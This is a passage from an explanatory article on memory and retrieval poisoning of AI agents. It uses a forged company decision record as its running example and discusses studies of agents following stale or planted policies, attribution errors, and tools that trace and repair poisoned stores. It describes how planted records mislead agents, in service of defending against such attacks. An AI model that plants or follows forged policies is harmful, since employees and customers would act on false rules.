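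In the main run, agents opened the note's source in only 20% of episodes. Where the ban had been withdrawn, they followed the outdated note in 77% of their decisions. That rate was about 75% both in a repeat with new wording and in a version about choosing a supplier. Agents opened the source much more often, 67% of the time, when the note left out the bad result and the ban. They seem to check a note less often when it reads like a settled rule, although the experiment can't show why.

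The researcher then replaced one of the agent's two choices with the source behind the ban. The number of decisions that matched the current record rose from 34 of 150 to 145 of 150, although the agents still saw only two sources. Ten more models showed the same pattern, for a total of 16. They include recent ones such as Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, so the weakness isn't limited to older models. Results for individual models were less stable. Claude Sonnet 5 missed the important source 24% of the time in the main run and 64% in a later one.

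The problem depended on how much the agent could check. Another experiment with the original six models varied the limit.

| Sources the agent could open | Opened the source behind the ban | Expected from random choice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 17% |
| 2 | 17% | 33% |
| 3 | 42% | 50% |
| 4 | 89% | 67% |

One sentence added to the instructions told agents to prefer notes that restrict one of the actions under consideration. In a store with three notes that stated bans or limits, agents with two sources to open then made 150 of 150 decisions in line with the current record, up from 16 without it. Telling them to check the oldest notes changed nothing. Showing the date of the latest source beside each note didn't measurably help either, perhaps because a date shows that something has changed but not whether the change matters.

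The perfect score calls for some caution because the outdated ban always concerned the most tempting action, so the advice led agents almost directly to it. One researcher wrote all the scenarios and ran all the repeats, and agents never had more than six notes. In every error, agents obeyed a ban that no longer applied. An agent working from an old summary of supplier exemptions might make the opposite mistake and allow something the board had since forbidden. The extra sentence might not help there because it directs attention to restrictions. A company could word it to cover permissions as well, but the study didn't test that.

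An agent that uses a decision store mostly doesn't have to choose which records to check. The limit in the experiment represents the work of reading evidence, whereas looking up a record's status takes only a quick database query. Software can check every record that a search returns before the agent sees any of them, and can add the current version when it finds an old one. The agent still has to choose what to check when it works from reports and summaries that mention dozens of decisions. The company could tell it to look up any of those decisions that permits or forbids what the employee wants to do.

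Checking whether a record is current can backfire if an attacker controls the status. In the main run, agents shown the record marked as current followed it in 145 of 150 decisions. That is the right behaviour when the archive hasn't been tampered with, but if an attacker had set the status, it would lead an agent from DR-112 to DR-287. The software should therefore work out the status from changes that the board has signed, and ignore any status given in the record itself.

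### What a citation should show

The employee sees only "DR-287" and a link to the record, so they can't tell from the citation whether the board approved it. A more useful citation would show the record's version, approver, and signature status, and whether the decision is current.

| Part of the citation | DR-112 | DR-287 |
|---|---|---|
| Version | Version 1, March 2025; text unchanged | Version 1, November 2025; text unchanged |
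| Approver | Security board | Names the security board, but the store has no approval from it |
| Signature status | Valid signatures from two board members | Valid signature from an agent's account, which can't approve decisions |
| Current status | Current; checked 9 June 2026 | Not in force; claims to replace DR-112 without approval |

The version line matters because a record keeps the same number when someone edits it. The citation should link to the exact version the agent read, and the software can warn the employee if that version differs from the signed text.

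Software should fill in all four parts from the store's protected data. If the model wrote them, it might copy "Approver: security board" from the text of DR-287 and make the forgery look official. The approver's name should also link to the signed approval, so that an employee who followed the link for DR-287 would find no signed approval.

A green tick or the word "verified" in the signature line could suggest that somebody checked the facts, when it might mean only that a program signed its own extract. "Two board members signed this text" is more accurate, and it remains accurate even if the board members made a mistake. The current status should include the time of the check, because an employee may reread a saved answer months later.

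Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues propose giving agents similar information, with each search result showing who created an entry, when it last changed, and through which system. They expect this would have exposed all five of their attacks that added new entries, but they haven't tested it. In *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked*, agents followed the status line closely once they had opened the right record. Neither the proposal nor this result shows whether people read or understand such details, and an employee in a hurry may look only at the first word of the answer.

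The software should therefore act on the same four checks before the agent replies. The agent shouldn't be able to answer "Yes" based on a record that lacks a valid approval. For Norvane, the answer could begin, "No. DR-112 requires encryption for every customer export," and then mention that an exemption appears in an unapproved record. The April summary doesn't link to any decision, so the software can't fill in a citation for it. If the agent finds only the summary, it should answer that the company has no approved exemption on file.

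## Tracing a false answer to its source and repairing the store

Suppose the company has none of these checks in June, and the agent replies that three company documents confirm Norvane's exemption. The employee forwards the reply to a member of the security board, who knows that the board never granted it. The company now has to find out why the agent was wrong and who else has relied on the same mistake.

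### Why the model gets the blame

An agent may tell an employee to break a rule because its store contains a false policy. If the log shows no alert from any safety filter, an engineer might reasonably conclude that the model invented the exemption, and retrain it. Ahad and colleagues call this mistake the "Misattribution Gap". In their hypothetical example, a company finds customer numbers in reports to its board and retrains the model. The violation stops for one reporting cycle and then returns, because the false policy is still in the store.

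Retraining changes the model's parameters, but DR-287 is in a separate database, so the search will give the retrained model the same record the next time someone asks about Norvane. Training might make the model reject exemptions for a while, but it would then reject genuine ones too. Switching to another model is no more promising, since the planted policies in that study affected all five models.

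Ahad and colleagues claim that field data already show 31 organisations caught in this cycle. In their source, Microsoft's survey of promotional links, the 31 companies were the ones trying to plant content, so the figure is not evidence that anyone has retrained a model by mistake.

The mistake is easier to avoid when the agent cites its source, because an engineer who opens DR-287 will see that the model reported it correctly. But an agent that finds only the April supplier summary has no decision to cite, so its claim may look like a hallucination.

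### What three attribution methods concluded

Ahad and colleagues tested whether software would make the same mistake as the engineer. They ran three methods from Shaokun Zhang and colleagues (2025) on 64 cases in which a planted policy had caused a violation. In each method, a language model reads the log of a failed task and looks for the cause.

| Method | How the model reads the log | Verdict in the 64 cases |
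|---|---|---|
| All at once | The whole log together | Memory in 32, the model in 32 |
| Binary search | Half the log at a time, narrowing down | The model in all 64 |
| Step by step | One step after another | "Memory ambiguous" in all 64 |

The paper's abstract mentions only the binary search result. Ahad and colleagues argue that a company would retrain after the ambiguous verdicts too, but a verdict that mentions memory could just as well prompt someone to check the store.

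Planted policies had caused all 64 violations, so the test can't show whether any method distinguishes a bad record from a bad model. Software that always named memory as the cause would have scored 100%, and the first method's even split is what coin tosses would give. Ahad and colleagues also report a p-value of 5 × 10⁻²² for binary search, which is 0.465⁶⁴, the chance that a method with 53.5% accuracy would be wrong 64 times in a row. The 53.5% comes from a different task, finding which agent in a team caused an ordinary failure, so the p-value adds little to the clear evidence that binary search did badly here.

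### A theorem about audits that ignore the store

Ahad and colleagues also offer a proof that some audits must fail. They compare a normal model that reads a poisoned store with a misaligned model, one that training has left inclined to break the rule, that reads a clean store. They claim that for any sequence of logs L₁, …, L_T from the first system, the second could produce an identical sequence. If so, an auditor who examines only the model and its logs could never tell the two systems apart.

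The proof replaces the planted document with harmless filler that is supposed to get the same search rank. It then adjusts the second model until that model breaks the rule as often as the first.

But the proof defines a log as including the retrieved texts. One log would contain the false policy and the other the filler, so the two aren't identical. Ahad and colleagues answer that the false policy looks legitimate and no filter flagged it. That explains why an auditor might overlook the difference, but an auditor could still find it. The filler may also rank differently, because the proof matches only the length of its vector, while the ranking also depends on direction.

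The argument is stronger for logs that hold only outputs and filter verdicts. Even then, an auditor can rerun the model with an empty store, where a normal model should follow the rule and a misaligned one should keep breaking it. The theorem is best read as a warning about logs that record too little and audits that leave out the store. If the company's log records the exact version of every record the agent received, the engineer can at least see that DR-287 was among them.

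### Removing one record at a time

The same idea of running the task again can identify the record responsible. Ahad and colleagues call their version Counterfactual Composition Testing:

1. Run the task three times with the full store. If fewer than two runs show the violation, stop, because there is no stable failure to explain.
2. List the records, starting with those that searches return most often.
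3. Remove the first record and run the task three more times.
4. If the violation disappears from at least two of the three runs, name that record as the cause. Otherwise, put it back and try the next one.

They tried this on 25 attack scenarios and 14 harmless ones, built from eight planted documents and three models. The test identified the planted document in 21 attacks. Excluding one attack that didn't reproduce reliably gives the reported detection rate of 87.5% (21 of 24). In the three missed attacks, gpt-oss-20b kept including patient identifiers after the removal, as it had in the test of persistent labels.

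There were no false alarms, but 14 scenarios can't rule out a true rate of up to about 23%. If the harmless scenarios contained no violation, the first step would also have ended most of those tests before any record could be flagged. The result came from the sixth attempt, after the researchers changed the number of trials and replaced a planted document. The earlier attempts found 76% to 84% of the 25 attacks, and two of them each raised one false alarm, so the 87.5% is probably somewhat too high for new cases.

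The test needs at most 3(k + 1) runs of the task for k retrieved records. That is 15 runs for four records but 1,203 for a whole store of 400, so it makes sense to start with the records the agent received.

In the Norvane case, those are DR-112, DR-287, the January review and the April summary. The test would probably fail:

| Removed | What still supports the exemption | Likely answer |
|---|---|---|
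| Nothing | DR-287, review, summary | Exempt |
| DR-287 | Review, summary | Exempt |
| Review | DR-287, summary | Exempt |
| Summary | DR-287, review | Exempt |
| DR-112 | DR-287, review, summary | Exempt |
| DR-287, review and summary together | Nothing | Not exempt |

Removing any single record does not change the answer, so the test does not identify a cause. Ahad and colleagues suggest testing combinations when attackers plant several narrow documents. Four records have 15 possible combinations, which take up to 48 runs to test, but 15 records have 32,767. If the store shows that the review and the summary came from DR-287, the investigator can remove all three at once.

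Tan, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *MemAudit*, tried another remedy for the same weakness. Their software removes each retrieved memory, replays the task and measures how much the harm falls. It also gives each memory m an anomaly score,

anomaly(m) = Σ contradiction(m, n) × similarity(m, n), summed over related memories n,

and ranks memories by a weighted mix of the two scores. Against MINJA, which plants false records through ordinary questions, removing the top-ranked memories cut the attack's success on GPT-4o from 70% to zero in question answering and from 83.3% to zero with a reasoning agent. With a DeepSeek model, 10% of the question-answering attacks still worked.

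The false records made up 15% to 20% of memory in those tests, so most of a false record's neighbours were probably genuine. For Norvane, the anomaly score would be highest for the genuine decision, DR-112, which contradicts three related documents, while each of those contradicts only DR-112. If the similarities are about equal, DR-112 gets three times the score of any other record. Its removal score is zero like the rest, so the software would recommend deleting it.

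### Asking which records support the answer

*Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes RAGForensics, a system that avoids repeated removals. It starts from a question and an answer that a user has reported as wrong. It retrieves the five texts closest to the question and asks a language model whether each one would lead to the reported answer, regardless of whether that answer is true. It sets aside the texts that would and searches again until it has found five that wouldn't.

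Zhang and colleagues tested it on three attacks and three public question sets, with 50 wrong answers for each combination. It classified between 97.4% and 99.6% of texts correctly, wrongly flagging at most 2.7% of genuine texts and missing at most 3.2% of planted ones. They report that, on one set, performance held up as they raised the number of planted texts per question from 5 to 40. Adding the correct answer to a planted text, much as DR-287 mentions DR-112, didn't help the attacker either.

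RAGForensics judges each text separately, so one false record can't keep another from being flagged. It should flag DR-287, the review and the summary, since all three support the exemption. To recognise a model's own mistakes, the software removes the flagged texts and runs the question again. If the same wrong answer comes back, Zhang and colleagues conclude that planted texts didn't cause it.

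Ahad and colleagues report that RAGForensics detected none of their 25 attacks, which they attribute to documents designed to pass content classifiers. But RAGForensics checks whether a text supports the answer, not whether it looks harmful. A policy that tells agents to include customer numbers clearly supports a report that includes them, so the result is surprising. The researchers may have used a version that applied a different test. A minority of their documents never named the identifier, which would make the link harder to detect in those cases only. The result is therefore weak evidence against the original method.

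Both methods need someone who already knows that the answer is wrong. If an employee wrongly complains about an answer that states the rule in DR-112, RAGForensics will flag DR-112 for supporting that answer, and removing the record might well change the answer. Neither method can find a deleted record, so if someone has removed DR-112 and the agent reports that no rule exists, the investigator has to compare the store with its log.

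### Repairing the Norvane records

Once the board confirms that it never approved DR-287, the company can repair the store in this order:

1. Copy the store, the search index and the logs before changing anything. Otherwise, nobody will be able to reproduce the false answer or find out which account planted the record.
2. Quarantine DR-287, so that investigators can open it but no search returns it. Cancel its supersession of DR-112.
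3. Find every document and answer that depended on DR-287, and withdraw the documents until someone has checked them.
4. Restore the last state that the signed log can verify, then add back the genuine decisions made since.
5. Rebuild the search index from the repaired records, because the old one may still hold passages from DR-287.
6. Tell the people who relied on the exemption.

Restoring a backup is not enough to complete the fourth step. A backup from October 2025 would contain no trace of DR-287, but it would also lack every decision the board has made since. The company also has to block the route by which the record entered the store. If software extracted the exemption from an email and that email is left in place, the exemption could return, as the deleted itinerary did in *Safe Personal RSI*.

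To find dependent documents, the software treats each item as a point in a graph and draws an arrow from every source to whatever someone made from it. The affected set is everything that can be reached from DR-287:

| Item | Made from | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| January review | DR-287 and genuine supplier documents | Remove the exemption and reissue |
| April summary | Reviews of 40 suppliers | Write it again from the corrected reviews |
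| June answer | DR-287, the review and the summary | Send the employee a correction |
| Unencrypted exports | The June answer | Ask Norvane to delete the files, and check whether customers must be told |

The summary contains no citation, so a search for "DR-287" would miss it. The company can find the summary only if the software recorded what the summarising agent read. No software repair can undo the damage in the last row, because restoring the store doesn't bring back files that have left the company.

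### Why deletion leaves copies behind

Deletion can work well when investigators know which entries to delete. When Gao and colleagues deleted known false entries from agents' memories and repeated the search, more than 90% of the poisoned answers no longer showed the effects of the poisoning.

Documents made from an entry are harder to deal with. *MEMOREPAIR* (Zhao, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tested six memory systems, including Mem0 and Graphiti, after a source had been deleted, corrected or made obsolete by a software change. Between 69.8% and 94.3% of the affected items remained available to the agent, and at least 92.4% of later actions still used invalid information.

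Their own method withdraws every affected item before repairing any of them, and returns an item to use only after repairing the items it depends on. In the example, the review has to be corrected before the summary. Exposure fell to 0%, but that follows from the design, because the experiment assumed a complete record of which items were derived from which. If that record lacked the link between the review and the summary, the summary would stay in use.

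Correcting the source also made more repairs possible than deleting it. When Zhao and colleagues only deleted the source, they could rebuild 22.4% of the repairable items in one benchmark and 5.1% in another. When they provided a corrected source, they could rebuild 45.1% and 33.1%. This is a good reason to restore DR-112 before rewriting the review.

### What recovery tests have found

Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026) ran the most detailed recovery test in *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions*. They built 150 cases in shopping, travel and customer support in which a faulty memory had already led an agent to a wrong answer. They identified the faulty memories for the repair software, which traced what depended on them, kept anything with independent support, and repeated only the steps that affected the final answer.

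The researchers then asked the agent the last question again in a new session, using the repaired memory. The fourth column is the product of their figures and shows how many of all the cases stayed repaired.

| Repair method | Answer repaired | Failed again, if repaired | Stayed repaired | Harmless memories kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete all retrieved memories | 34% | 43% | 19% | 79% |
| Clear the whole memory | 41% | 20% | 33% | 0% |
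| Audit modelled on *MemAudit* | 32% | 29% | 23% | 98% |
| Language model judges what to repair | 77% | 12% | 68% | 100% |
| Trace dependencies, repeat selected steps | 85% | 27% | 63% | 100% |
| Trace dependencies, repeat nearly all steps | 84% | 7% | 78% | 100% |

The selective method repaired the most answers, but more than a quarter of those repairs didn't last. Repeating nearly all the steps did better but took 24 model calls per case instead of about six. For a company with a few serious incidents, the extra calls are probably worth it. Failures returned most often, in 78% of repaired cases, when an outdated memory had survived a failed update or deletion, which is the closest match to a restored DR-058.

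The test provides less evidence about copies. Of 143 memories derived from affected material, the software judged that 141 had independent support, and it quarantined none. It keeps any item that has at least one unaffected source, even if that source supports only part of the content. Under this rule, the whole January review, including the exemption, could stay in use because it cites a genuine delivery contract. Wang and colleagues ran each configuration once, mainly on GPT-4o. The selective method repaired 68% of 50 further cases adapted from another benchmark, most of which had several faulty memories.

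Documents that mix true and false content are a problem for other methods too. *memorywire* (2026) reports a recovery test with 30 poisoned entries, in which provenance and rollback worked best. Every automatic method that kept the rest of the memory failed when the false content was inside an otherwise genuine entry. The software now sends such entries to a person for review, which is sensible. Content detectors used alone for repair scored 0.036, where doing nothing scores zero.

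Careless removal of false content can also damage harmless memories. In the repair test of *MemSecBench*, 86.3% of the poisoned cases passed the check for removing the false content, but only 62.5% passed the check for preserving harmless memories. None of these recovery tests used a store of approved company decisions. Signed records and a short list of canonical decisions should make such a store easier to repair, but nobody has measured by how much.

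*Revoked but Still Authoritative* (2026) cites earlier work that calls verified forgetting an open problem. Forgetting is hard to verify partly because investigators can count only the copies they have found. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) defines a complete rollback by the affected items that investigators discovered. If the company finds DR-287 and the review but misses the summary, it can report that it repaired two out of two items.

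A behavioural test can expose some of what the count misses. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a benchmark that compares systems that once stored a since-deleted item with systems that never saw it. The company could build a clean test store from the board's signed decisions, then query it and the repaired store about Norvane in new sessions, wording the question several ways. If only the repaired store produces an exemption, a copy has survived. Employees also need a way to reopen the case, because someone may still have the April summary in an old email.
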